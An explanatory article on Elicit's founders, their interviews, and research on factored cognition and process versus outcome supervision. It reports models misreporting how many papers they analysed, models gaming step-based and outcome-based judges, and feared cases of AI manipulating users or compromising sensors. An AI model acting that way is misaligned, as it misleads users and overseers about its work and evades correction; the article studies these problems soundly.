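# Elicit founders Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller on The Cognitive Revolution

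## The three interviews and the company behind them

Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller argue that AI is more trustworthy when people can supervise its reasoning as well as its conclusions. They founded Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant of the same name. Scientists use it to find papers, extract their data and combine their findings, and several of the largest drug companies use it too. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, has interviewed the pair three times.

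The first conversation, *The Reasoning Revolution with Ought's Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller*, came out on 6 April 2023, about three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The founders were still running Ought, the nonprofit research lab where Elicit began, and the chapters range from Ought's six years of experiments to the difficulty of evaluating a model's work. *Unbounded AI-Assisted Research with Elicit Founders Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun* followed on 3 April 2024, six months after Elicit became a separate company. Its subjects include breaking tasks into parts, how often models make things up, and the move from nonprofit to business. The third, *Radically Better Reasoning*, came out on 17 June 2026 and is about the value of the founders' ideas now that models reason at length on their own.

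Labenz is a friendly interviewer. He introduced the third episode by saying he hoped the founders were "right and successful". But he also raised the awkward point that the strong reasoners of 2026 are not quite what the founders had in mind when they started.

### What changed in the models

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by writing one fragment of text at a time. A model that predicts text well may still be wrong or unhelpful, so developers train it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. David Bau, who studies how such networks work internally, told Persuasion that training strengthens a system's connections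 when it gets answers right and weakens them when it gets something wrong, billions of times over. He called it a "mystery" how the network then manages to do well.

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If asked whether a drug works, it might write several pages of false starts and corrections, then a two-line conclusion. If the reward depends only on the conclusion, bad reasoning receives the same reward as good reasoning that reaches the same conclusion.

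OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, between the second and third interviews. The new models helped Elicit because they could take on much longer research tasks, but their makers mostly hid the chain of thought from users, and Elicit had built its case on reasoning that people can see.

### From Ought to Elicit

Stuhlmüller had been preparing for powerful AI since he was a teenager in a Bavarian village. After school he started a company, hoping to get rich and use the money to influence how AI developed. He "did not become rich", he said in Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an April 2024 interview with different hosts. He studied cognitive science instead, earned a doctorate at MIT on programming languages for AI, and then took a research post at Stanford. He wanted to build tools that help people reason more clearly and make better decisions.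 A university was a poor place to build them because academics struggle to hire good engineers, and a startup seemed premature when nobody knew how to put reasoning into machines. So he set up a nonprofit lab, Ought, which had a mission statement by 2017.

Byun came from financial technology and had a background in marketing. She became interested in AI in 2015, when a close friend was struggling with her mental health and Byun could find no help for her short of hospital. In 2019 she decided to build something of her own, and a mutual friend introduced her to Stuhlmüller. They vetted each other in a shared document that grew to about 50 pages of questions and answers. Stuhlmüller counts her as a co-founder because Ought and Elicit became very different from what he had started. The name Ought reflects a worry she still describes, that society was building an extremely powerful optimizer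 without having worked out what it ought to optimize.

No language model in 2018 or 2019 could do the work that Ought wanted to study, so people stood in for the models. One participant read a whole text, and another, who had read much less of it, had to judge the first one's work. This imitated a future in which an AI reads far more than its human overseer could. The lab developed from these trials the two ideas that run through all its later work. Factored cognition splits a large question into small ones that people can check separately, and process supervision judges a system on its steps.

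At the start of 2021 Ought decided to build a product. Byun told Latent Space the reason was that a product reaches people directly, while a researcher publishes and then waits for someone else to use the result. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022, Ought gave a reason more closely tied to research. Its early experiments had lacked a natural task, so the lab had to choose between breaking up reasoning about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the team could not tell whether the method or the task was at fault. Having users, and a plan for what to offer them next, made it much easier to choose a task.

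Ought acknowledged that its customers' needs could conflict with its research goals. An impressive demonstration may be useless to customers, and sometimes the best fix for a customer's problem is using a bigger model, from which researchers learn nothing about alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). The lab thought it was managing this tension, but said good choices would probably be harder if it were a for-profit.

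Thirteen months later, on 25 September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to a new company, Elicit, and that most of its staff had moved there. Three directors without conflicts of interest, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision to sell with the help of an independent valuation. The nonprofit kept an equity stake and expected to do very little for some years. Its board's main argument for the sale was that a company could raise the money to scale up.

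Elicit is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its owners' returns. Byun told Latent Space that this form lets the company be "opinionated about how we make money". She also saw little conflict between purpose and profit, since a research tool that fails to help people find the truth will not sell. But buyers can only reward good reasoning if they can recognize it. Stuhlmüller conceded this two years later in Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from a letter to investors. He wrote that organizations like to buy things with clear, measurable benefits, and that the quality of a hard judgement is not easy to measure.

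Investors have still backed the company. It started with a $9 million seed round, led by the fund Fifty Years and announced on the day of the split. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of Novartis, also invested their own money. Stuhlmüller recalls other investors telling him that researchers have no money and that he should build a legal assistant. In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation, in a round led by Spark Capital and Footwork. By the company's own count, its monthly users doubled from 200,000 to 400,000 between the two rounds.

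### From a list of claims to a research agent

Elicit's first version was a forecasting tool that helped people turn a hunch about, say, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan into a probability distribution. The founders had considered literature review but dropped it because they expected everyone else to build that. After some months they concluded that people were held back by a lack of research to base the probabilities on, not by the probabilities themselves. Meanwhile, strangers kept signing up through a nearly blank web page, and they overwhelmingly gave "literature review" as their reason on the sign-up form.

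Stuhlmüller built the first prototype over a weekend. A user could ask, for example, how creatine affects cognition and get back a list of claims. The claims were more or less based on papers and often irrelevant. The team printed the bad results and hung them on the wall to keep themselves ashamed of the product.

They settled on the systematic review as their model, a literature review that finds, screens, extracts and combines studies by rules fixed in advance. Doctors and policymakers rely on such reviews because the rules make it harder to pick studies that suit a conclusion, and because another team can repeat the work. Byun told Latent Space that a review takes about five people more than a year. They gather perhaps 10,000 papers and narrow them down to hundreds, or to 50. Two people usually extract the key details from each paper, and a third reviews their work. This structure makes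 the job tedious for people but well suited to software.

Elicit took over the steps gradually. By early 2024 it could search for papers by meaning rather than keywords, summarize them, and fill a table with details from each one, such as the number of participants. Users could add columns with their own instructions. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, wrote up a demonstration by Byun in *Recap of AI powered search tool* (2024). He found this table the most useful part, and noted that the company disclosed little about how it had arrived at its impressive figures for accuracy and time saved. In February 2025 Elicit released a single product that covered the full sequence of search, screening, extraction and writing.

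That product still followed a fixed sequence of steps. In March or April of 2025 the company began to rebuild Elicit around agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses its own next steps, such as what to search for, which paper to open and when to run a calculation. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that the difficulty was to gain this flexibility while still promising that the software treats document 9,999 exactly as it treated document 5. To do this, Elicit created a small programming language in which the agent writes a procedure that the software then runs as written. The first agents reached customers in December 2025, and in August 2026, two months after the interview, Elicit introduced a fuller Research Agent for "high-stakes decisions". Stuhlmüller tested the new system by uploading an old workshop paper that he thought he had done badly. The agent redid the computational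 experiments in about ten minutes.

Academics and other individuals who want a quick, well-cited synthesis are still the largest group of users. A smaller group runs full systematic reviews. Since 2025, the company has tried hardest to win customers in the life sciences. By April 2026 it had agreements with about 30 percent of the top 20 pharmaceutical companies, and in June Labenz put the number at seven of the top 20 life sciences companies. Early in a drug's development, biologists use Elicit to rank thousands of genes or possible drug targets. Near the end, commercial and medical teams use it to decide which patients a drug should be for and to justify its price to regulators and insurers. Much of this work used to go to outside services firms, so Elicit competes more with those firms than with other software.

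These contracts are evidence that large companies find the tool worth paying for, but they are little evidence that its conclusions are right. Outside testing is a better guide to its accuracy. For example, NNLM's project page *Evaluation of Elicit AI for Clinical Inquiry* describes a six-month trial of Elicit on clinical questions, planned by librarians and nursing researchers at UC Davis Health.

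### Better reasoning as a response to AI risk

Elicit's stated mission is to "radically improve reasoning for high-stakes decisions". Drug pricing fits that description, but Stuhlmüller worries more about advanced AI. In his letter to investors, he gave a median estimate of 2030 for AI R&D parity, the point at which leading AI labs would rather fire all their human researchers than all their AIs. He took the figure from forecasters who have studied the question more closely, such as Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, and stressed that a median leaves plenty of room for an earlier date. Perhaps two years after parity, AI might run its entire supply chain, from chip factories to power plants.

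He thinks this plausibly leads, by default, to radical inequality as human labour loses its value, and to shifts in power that include AI-supported authoritarianism. He also expects danger from new bioweapons and cyberattacks, and existential risk from AI systems whose aims differ from their makers'. He does not believe the world is on track to reduce these risks to a reasonable level in time.

Stuhlmüller sees two ways to respond, apart from getting lucky. Governments and labs can agree to slow the development of more capable models and use the time for regulation and institution building, or they can keep the pace and use early AI systems to speed up that same work. The second option has nearly the same effect as the first if AI helps with planning and coordination more than it adds to the danger. Elicit is supposed to help meet that condition. At present AI adds more to the danger than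 it helps, because it improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, and much more slowly at strategy and policy.

Better reasoning tools may not make anyone safer. A reader in the 2022 question session pointed out that people can use good reasoning to plan nearly anything, including military robots. Ought replied that tools work best for the purpose their makers had in mind, and that it could monitor and restrict misuse. I think the first claim is more convincing for a literature search engine than for the "general-purpose reasoning" that Ought named in the same session as its eventual goal.

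Stuhlmüller is unsure about the outcome. When Labenz asked him how humanity was doing, he brought up the joke about the man who jumps off a roof and says, halfway down, that so far all is well. He thinks models that companies optimize to look good and persuade could leave people reasoning worse than before. But he also thinks people who reason a little better might notice that better reasoning deserves more effort, and so improve further.

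Elicit has started with the health economics departments of drug companies, which estimate whether a medicine is worth its cost. Stuhlmüller chose this field because nobody can easily check the answers, the work pays well, and it draws on science, economics and regulation. He acknowledged to investors that much of health economics consists of persuading authorities that a drug is worthwhile, and that it has little to do with managing the arrival of advanced AI. He also told them that it relies on clinical trials and insurance records, while the hardest decisions in geopolitics or AI governance have no such data. He wants Elicit to hire for policy and government work earlier than would feel right in normal times, because relationships with officials take years to build and he forecasts that only about four years remain.

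## Breaking a research question into steps that can be checked

Factored cognition depends on small questions that people can check separately, so Ought wanted each one to be "independently meaningful", meaning that someone who sees only that question should still be able to tell what a good answer would be. A chain of thought lacks this property because it is one continuous text, in which the model may drop an argument, return to it later, or rely on something from three pages earlier. A reader who doubts one paragraph cannot have someone else check just that paragraph, because it makes sense only with the rest. In factored cognition, each sub-question has its own input and recorded answer, so a person or another model can redo one without redoing the others.

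### Iron supplements and placebos

Ought gave the example of a person who wonders whether iron supplements would help or harm them. They first clarify the question by specifying the kind of iron, the benefits they hope for, and what would settle it. Then they search for papers using the question and related terms.

Next they check every paper against the same criteria. It must address their question or a closely related one, in people like them. It must be a randomized controlled trial, which assigns treatments by chance, or a meta-analysis that pools such trials. Its risk of bias must be low enough, with no glaring flaws. They discard any paper that fails one of these tests and combine the rest into a summary that explains the evidence. If no papers are left, they relax the question and search again.

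A sceptical doctor could go through the discarded papers and dispute the exclusion of one without repeating the whole exercise. The doctor might also object to the procedure itself, because trials are often too small or too short to reveal rare harms. A rule that admits only trials could make the supplement look safer than it is, even if the person follows every step correctly. Ought admitted that its list was "far from a great process".

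The splitting can go much further. Suppose the question is whether a trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. Ought split this into one question about the participants and one about the researchers. For the participants, it helps to know whether there was a placebo and whether they knew who was taking it. A model can look for a placebo by picking out the paragraphs that seem relevant and judging whether each one states that there was one. A good answer gives a level of confidence and the phrases that support it, so a person can check it in seconds.

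Putting the answers back together takes more care. A clear "yes" for one paragraph is enough to establish that there was a placebo, but there may have been one even if the answer for every paragraph is "no". The paper might say that the control group took identical capsules filled with lactose, without using the word "placebo", or the information might be spread across two paragraphs. Whoever designs the split has to anticipate such cases.

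### What Ought tried

In a talk on what he called factored evaluation, Stuhlmüller described Ought's early trials with people. Two "experts" who had read a long article answered a judge's questions about it. One had to answer honestly, and the other had to trick the judge into choosing a plausible wrong answer. The judge could win only by asking smaller questions.

One article was about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. The question was whether it could have worked. One answer was that the approach had fundamental problems, and the other was that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. A judge who knows nothing about the project cannot choose between these answers, but can ask for the best argument on one side and learn that the television show *MythBusters* built a boat from the material.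 The judge can then ask whether the presenters thought this would work at full scale. The two experts then have to produce quotations, and one quotation shows that the presenters doubted it. This gives the judge a reason to prefer the first answer without having read the article.

Ought had taken about six months to arrive at this design, and Stuhlmüller had no results to report yet. He hoped to learn within a year or so whether it worked for limited kinds of questions. The design also relied on the honest experts to do the right thing without a reward, which would not be a safe assumption about a trained model.

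Ought later tried the idea with language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Justin Reppert and colleagues wrote programs that put many sub-questions to a model and recorded every answer. When a program got something wrong, a person used the record to find the failed step, then improved that step, perhaps by splitting it again or giving the model more context. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo used in a trial, from 53% to 70% at judging how well participants had stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about papers on language processing.

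These gains are good evidence that splitting a task helps people find the faulty part, but weaker evidence that it produces reliable answers, since about a third of the answers were still wrong after all the repairs. The comparison was with simpler programs that used the models of the time, so we can't infer much from it about whether a reasoning model in 2026 would do better with the task in pieces.

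### A procedure that the model cannot skip

The founders' current argument for structure starts from a more basic failure, which is that a model may not analyse all the papers it is asked to. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution about an informal test that Elicit had run two days earlier. The team asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicology risks of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had analysed. By his account, the models answered that they had not analysed 100 papers. Someone who read only the finished analysis would not have noticed. The evidence is anecdotal, and Stuhlmüller sells an alternative. He did not say how many papers each system had read, but anyone could easily repeat the test.

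Elicit addresses this problem by having its agent write procedures in a small programming language, known as a domain-specific language. The language has commands for common research operations, such as screening a set of papers or extracting data from them, and each command uses models to read the papers. Given a question, the agent writes a short program that, for example, screens all the papers against a set of criteria, then extracts specific details from the ones that pass. Because ordinary software runs the program, the agent cannot stop at paper 40 of 10,000 and write up the results as if it had read the rest.

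Byun said no other model could make this guarantee. But Stuhlmüller had just told Labenz that Anthropic seemed to have launched a "workflows" feature with similar properties, so Elicit may not keep this advantage for long.

In the iron example, a person worked out the steps. Now the agent does, as Ought expected when it wrote that splitting up a task is just another sub-task. This makes the system far more flexible, but if the agent chooses a criterion badly, it will apply that criterion to all 10,000 papers, so users need to see the plan. According to Elicit, they can watch the Research Agent carry out its plan step by step. When the agent divides a question among sub-agents, up to 10 at a time, users can also open each sub-agent's session.

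Elicit promises on its *Research Agent* page that the hundredth result is "held to the same level of rigor as the first", which is more than software can guarantee. Software can ensure that the model gets the same instructions for the hundredth paper as for the first, but not that it follows them equally well.

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, found that an earlier version of Elicit scored two copies of the same paper differently against the same criteria in one set of results, including one at 4.8 and excluding the other at 4.1. It also accepted nine studies from before 2015, although the criteria explicitly ruled them out. That version predated the new language, but the language would not have prevented either mistake, because in both cases the step ran but the model's output was wrong.

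Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested this kind of consistency in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews* by running the same extractions from two user accounts, on the version of Elicit available before May 2025. The extracted values agreed 90% of the time, but the supporting quotations agreed only 46% of the time and the stated reasoning only 30%. These differences are not necessarily a sign of error, because two different explanations can both be sound. But someone who checks an answer by reading the explanation would probably see a different explanation on a second run.

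### How accurate the steps are

On 6 May 2026 Elicit published accuracy figures for each stage of a systematic review, from a test on 994 reviews produced by Cochrane, the best-known source of such reviews in medicine. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues presented matching figures at a conference that November, in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, and explained how they had measured them. Four of the eight authors worked at Pfizer and four at Elicit.

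| Stage | Reviews used | Result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 888 | 95% | Average share of a review's included studies that a search on its title retrieved |
| Abstract screening | 108 | 97% | Share of relevant papers that Elicit kept after reading the abstract |
| Full-text screening | 74 | 99% | Share of relevant papers that Elicit kept after reading the whole paper |
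| Extraction | 28 | 96% | Share of 319 extraction tasks on methods, participants and interventions that matched the published review |

Only the search test used close to 994 reviews. The two screening figures also don't measure how well Elicit rejects irrelevant papers. It rejected 92.5% of them at the abstract stage but only 70% at the full-text stage, so a person still has a lot to weed out. People are not clearly better at this. By Elicit's figures, two human reviewers working together keep 98% of relevant abstracts and reject 69% of irrelevant ones.

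A relevant paper has to be found by the search and pass both rounds of screening. If the three rates are independent, about 91% of relevant papers would get through (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99), so a review that should include 50 papers would miss four or five. The assumption of independence hardly matters, because the total loss would be 9% if each stage lost entirely different papers and 5% if the losses overlapped as much as possible. Whether the rates would be as high outside the test matters much more. They came from separate samples, and the search test counted only studies that Cochrane's reviewers had already found and that had a standard digital identifier.

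The 91% figure also doesn't measure how much the missing papers would change a review's results. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) points out that leaving out certain studies can reverse a review's conclusion, from favouring a drug to favouring a placebo, while leaving out others barely changes the numbers. It proposes judging these tools by whether the review reaches the same result, as well as by how many papers they find.

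Independent testers have reported much lower figures for older versions. Lau and Golder used Elicit Pro's Review mode in February and March 2025 to repeat four published reviews, on vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. Elicit's final selections contained an average of 39.5% of the eligible studies, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Its search retrieved 104 of the 195 publications included in the original reviews, and its screening then excluded 34 of those it had retrieved. However, about 42% of the papers Elicit selected were relevant, compared with under 8% of those the original teams had to screen, and it found 11 eligible studies those teams had missed. Lau and Golder recommended it for preliminary and supplementary searches.

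Some of the difference between 39.5% and 91% is real progress. The 2025 version considered only its 500 highest-ranked papers, while the 2026 version can gather up to 40,000. Lau and Golder also cite an April 2023 test in which Elicit found only 3 of 17 studies, so the trend is upward.

But some of the gap probably comes from who ran the test and how. In early 2025, Elicit reported that its screening correctly kept 94% of papers. In Lau and Golder's four reviews, at about the same time, it kept 67% of the relevant papers that the search had found. The two public health reviews had the worst results overall, perhaps because their criteria were harder to define precisely, though one of the two Cochrane reviews did little better. The 2026 figures warrant some of the same caution until outsiders have repeated the test on reviews they choose.

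Extraction follows a similar pattern, as Elicit does well on plain facts and worse on anything that needs interpretation. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, tested the August and September 2024 version on 20 trials. Only 4.3% of Elicit's entries were wrong or different from the human ones, but another 45.7% lacked something important. For the effects of the treatment, 19 of the 20 entries were incomplete. Most readers of a review want to know the effects, but Elicit's 96% figure covers only methods, participants and interventions.

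*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* also compared Elicit with human reviewers. Elicit was right about the study population every time, but only 77% of the time about details specific to the review. ChatGPT scored 80% on those details, and the two tools did not differ significantly overall. That is awkward for Elicit, whose case rests on working in a more structured way, although neither result measures the 2026 agent's performance.

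*Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a review that used Elicit between February and July 2026, cites the four-case comparison as the reason for also planning conventional searches. In one of the review's searches, Elicit ranked 5,000 records and put forward 20, and a human reviewer went through all 20 again.

### The line

Elicit also splits its own programming work into steps, using a system it calls "the line", after a factory line. An employee who sees a feature request in the company's Slack marks it with an emoji. Requests can also come from the customer support system. AI agents then write a specification, revise it, write the code, record a video of the feature being tested and review the code. The change goes into the development version of Elicit and then into the version customers use. At several points the system decides whether to call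 in a person, for instance because the specification is too vague or the change is too complicated to review automatically. In June 2026, 30 to 50 changes a week went through without anyone stepping in.

The process depends on correctly deciding when to call in a person. Stuhlmüller said that if the model is right only 80% of the time when it declares a change safe to review automatically, "that's not good enough", because Elicit does not want to break its product the other 20% of the time. At 40 changes a week, eight that needed a person's review would not get it. Elicit therefore sets the system to ask for help whenever there is doubt, even though this means less automation.

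He does not expect better models to solve this automatically. He said measurements show that AI can handle much longer tasks at a 50% success rate than at 80%, and Elicit often needs more than 80%. He would like an "ultra reliable" mode that guaranteed certain kinds of error would not occur. Dividing the work into stages has given Elicit obvious places to put its checks, but each check also relies on a model's judgement.

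### Whether sound steps add up

Labenz told the founders that he keeps running into the same puzzle in different fields. A biologist can know which genes are active in a cell and still not know what the cell will do next. Engineers can prove that a program is free of certain errors and still not know whether the whole system will behave as they want. Likewise, if a drug company broke the choice between two drugs into dozens of careful comparisons, he was not sure that the result would deserve trust. Perhaps good decision makers do something beyond these steps that nobody has written down.

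Others have raised similar doubts. In a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at dividing hard problems among themselves, and that this is a reason to doubt AI systems built on the same plan. Ought itself acknowledged that in computer vision and language processing, systems made of separate, understandable parts were now "much worse" than systems trained as a whole.

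Stuhlmüller conceded much of this in his reply. He thinks that reducing something like company strategy entirely to parts that can be formally verified is a "much rougher prospect", though perhaps not impossible. His more modest goal is to find as many checkable properties of a big judgement as possible, such as whether its claims contradict each other and whether Elicit reaches the same conclusion when it breaks the question down differently. These checks can be useful without being complete, because a company that is only trying to catch a model's mistakes benefits from each one it catches.

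This seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than the one Ought started with. If two ways of splitting up a drug decision lead to different answers, at least one is wrong, but two that agree may both have left out the same thing. Systematic reviews are an unusually favourable case because medical researchers have spent decades working out which steps a review needs and how to combine the results, while company strategy has no comparable established method.

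Byun described a decision of this harder kind, which was whether to hire a candidate for an executive job. She had so many interview notes and references that she worried about giving too much weight to the latest ones. She had already written down what the role required. She used Claude, because Elicit is not built for hiring, to collect evidence on about 20 separate points, such as whether the candidate consistently hit goals and could build a good team. After that, she rated each point and formed an overall view. Anyone could check a single rating against the interview notes, but she could not learn from the notes whether she had picked the right points or how to weigh a talent for hiring against a missed target.

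## Supervising the process or the outcome

Byun had to judge her candidate before anyone could know how the hire would turn out. A company with records of thousands of past hires could instead train a model on how well each one had worked out, without asking why the model preferred one candidate to another. Stuhlmüller and Byun described this choice in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* in April 2022. One of their examples was an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring.

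Outcome supervision would train the adviser on business returns, so it would learn to pick actions that look good in hindsight. Process supervision would train it to imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining each one thoroughly. A developer could also mix the two, for example by training the adviser to imitate choices that people made in advance and letting an opaque predictor of long-term returns pick between options that looked equally good. Ought expected most systems to fall somewhere in between.

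People use "process supervision" to mean training a model by scoring its steps, building a system from parts whose jobs they understand, or letting a user inspect the work. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, Elicit's users can follow the agent's plan, even though the models that carry it out learned from final results. Parts that look understandable also may not be. In MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess at an expert level, one network seems to represent how the game will unfold, but training adjusts it together with the other networks so that the program wins, so what it computes need not match anything a person would recognize as the game.

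### Two reasons to supervise the process

Ought's first argument was about usefulness. Developers can quickly and cheaply measure whether an AI keeps people watching videos or persuades them in short conversations. Forecasting decades ahead, making policy and doing alignment research would help the world handle AI well, but the results arrive slowly or never. For example, developers can't wait thirty years to learn a vaccine's effects before training a model to advise on approving it. However, people can often tell whether a short piece of such work is good. If developers can split a long task into short pieces that each make sense alone, they can train AI on human demonstrations and judgements of those pieces.

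Labenz's doubts about whether sound steps lead to a sound conclusion apply here too. The argument also assumes that people can recognize good reasoning in fields where they rarely see results. Medical researchers trust randomized trials partly because they have seen weaker methods give wrong answers. Someone supervising a thirty-year forecast has little such experience and might approve steps that sound sensible but don't improve the forecast.

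The second argument was about safety. Nobody can write down a measure for a goal like "cause no side effects that people would object to if they understood them", so developers use a stand-in that can't fully separate what is good from what seems good. If they optimize a system hard enough, it will raise its score in the easiest way available, and Ought worried that this could eventually include compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. There is no outcome score to game if people instead choose each part of the system because they understand its job and expect it to do that job well.

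*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the more everyday example of an assistant that developers train to maximize users' satisfaction. It might nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead score each action separately, the assistant could still change users' preferences, but training wouldn't reward it for doing so.

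This is a real advantage, but Ought overstates it by calling it "safety by construction". A model scored on its steps might still learn to produce steps that impress the judge without being good.

### Which approach takes over

Ought thought either approach could become hard to abandon once people adopted it. If a system has understandable parts and an overall score, someone can almost always raise the score by training all the parts together. The parts then drift from their original functions until nobody can interpret them separately.

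For the opposite case, Ought imagined an advanced system that protects its own structure. One part suggests changing some weights to improve results, and another part rejects the change because it would leave a component without a clear job. Ought admitted that this was less likely to hold, since it works only within a single system and requires a fairly sharp distinction between components with clear jobs and those without.

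A reader of the essay asked why anyone would build in such a rule when under strong pressure to improve the overall score. The reader thought cost was a more plausible reason. A company that makes robotic arms could combine a general vision network with a general movement network, because many customers share the cost of training each one. This is closer to what happened at Elicit, which mostly connects general models that other companies have trained.

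The history of AI favours training everything together. Researchers call this the bitter lesson, after an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods using more computing power keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. Ought conceded the point for vision and language. It also noted that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps, and that their researchers leaned towards training on outcomes even where this worked worse.

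Ought thought process supervision was worth continuing to work on even if it did not win straight away. If early advanced systems caused trouble, Ought expected people to switch to process supervision for the most important uses, provided somebody had already learned how to build systems that way.

### The mathematics experiments

Uesato and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison on a language task, using grade-school maths problems. One model learned from whether its final answers were correct, and another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Their error rates were almost the same, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But when human raters checked the reasoning behind correct answers, they found at least one mistake in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the other's. In one problem, a man used six face masks a day and the model had to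 work out how many he used in two days. It wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and gave the correct answer of 12.

The raters often disagreed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Another result made the distinction between supervising the process and supervising the outcome less clear. The researchers trained a reward model, which scores another model's work, to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. Its scores agreed with human labels of the individual steps 85% of the time, but agreed only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it had learned from. The researchers suspected that recognizing a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They also trained a model on these scores instead of directly on whether its final answers were correct. When the reward model picked the best of each model's solutions, 5.5% of the new model's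 solutions with correct answers contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 12.4% for the model trained directly on outcomes.

They warned that this might not carry over to other fields. In maths, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding answers also encourages sound steps. But manipulating a user could raise their reported satisfaction.

OpenAI followed with a larger experiment on competition problems, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. For each new problem, the model ranked many solutions by the probability that every step was correct. Its top choice was right for 78% of the test problems. On recent science and maths exams, its top choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8%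 for a reward model trained on final answers.

They attributed the improvement to more precise feedback. On hard problems, most solutions contain a mistake, so learning that an answer is wrong gives little information. A label on the first bad step shows where the mistake is.

Lightman and colleagues cited Ought's essay for the safety argument. They also reported that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. Elicit made a similar case in February 2024, arguing for "alignment windfalls".

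Lightman and colleagues trained only the judge and deliberately did not use its scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they could not learn whether that model would start to game the judge. Their experiment therefore supported a narrower claim than the one in OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which described the method as directly training a model to produce a chain of thought that humans endorse.

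### DeepSeek-R1 and training on answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model and explained its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two equally weighted rewards for an early version called R1-Zero, one for correct final answers and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Neither depended on whether the reasoning was sound. DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

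The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training procedure compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Every step in an answer gets the same advantage, so training encourages a bad step in a correct solution as much as the good steps around it.

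R1-Zero's score on a demanding American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor's. It also learned to reconsider its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language. In a separate test, the language reward slightly reduced performance. If readable reasoning counts as a safety benefit, that reduction is a small alignment tax of the ordinary, positive kind.

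DeepSeek had tried rewarding steps and given up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects developed, summarizes the reasons from DeepSeek's original report. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. When a model learns to game the judge, developers also have to keep retraining the judge.

For maths and code, DeepSeek scored R1's answers with fixed rules, such as comparing a number with the known answer or running a program against tests, and avoided trained judges of steps or outcomes. R1 showed that a reliable automatic check can beat a judge that makes mistakes. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of methods for training reasoning, goes too far when it treats R1's success as evidence that judges of steps are easier to game than judges of outcomes.

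Ought's first argument therefore holds up fairly well after R1. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had no reliable check for tasks such as writing, and that a model could learn to exploit a trained judge if training went on too long. It used rewards from such judges only in the last 400 steps of training. Stuhlmüller described the same limitation from a user's point of view in 2026, when he said the models were "surprisingly useless" for planning Elicit's strategy, even with access to his email and company data.

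### Whether a model can game a judge of steps

In *Stop Summation* (2025), researchers trained models on step scores. When a solution's value was the sum of its steps' scores, the model learned to write more thinking steps and fewer steps that solved the problem. Another scoring rule accidentally penalized solutions with many steps, so the model put everything into one step, which defeated the purpose of judging steps separately. The paper proposes valuing a solution by its worst step and adding rewards for verifiably correct answers. Even with those rewards, one training run collapsed when the researchers doubled the weight on the step scores.

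*Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that judges of steps have also had less scrutiny than judges of outcomes, and cites evidence that step judges often rely on shallow signs of consistency. These results contradict the idea that supervising steps removes the incentive to cheat. A model still has that incentive whenever training rewards whatever a fallible judge approves, and the cheating may be harder to notice because each step looks reasonable.

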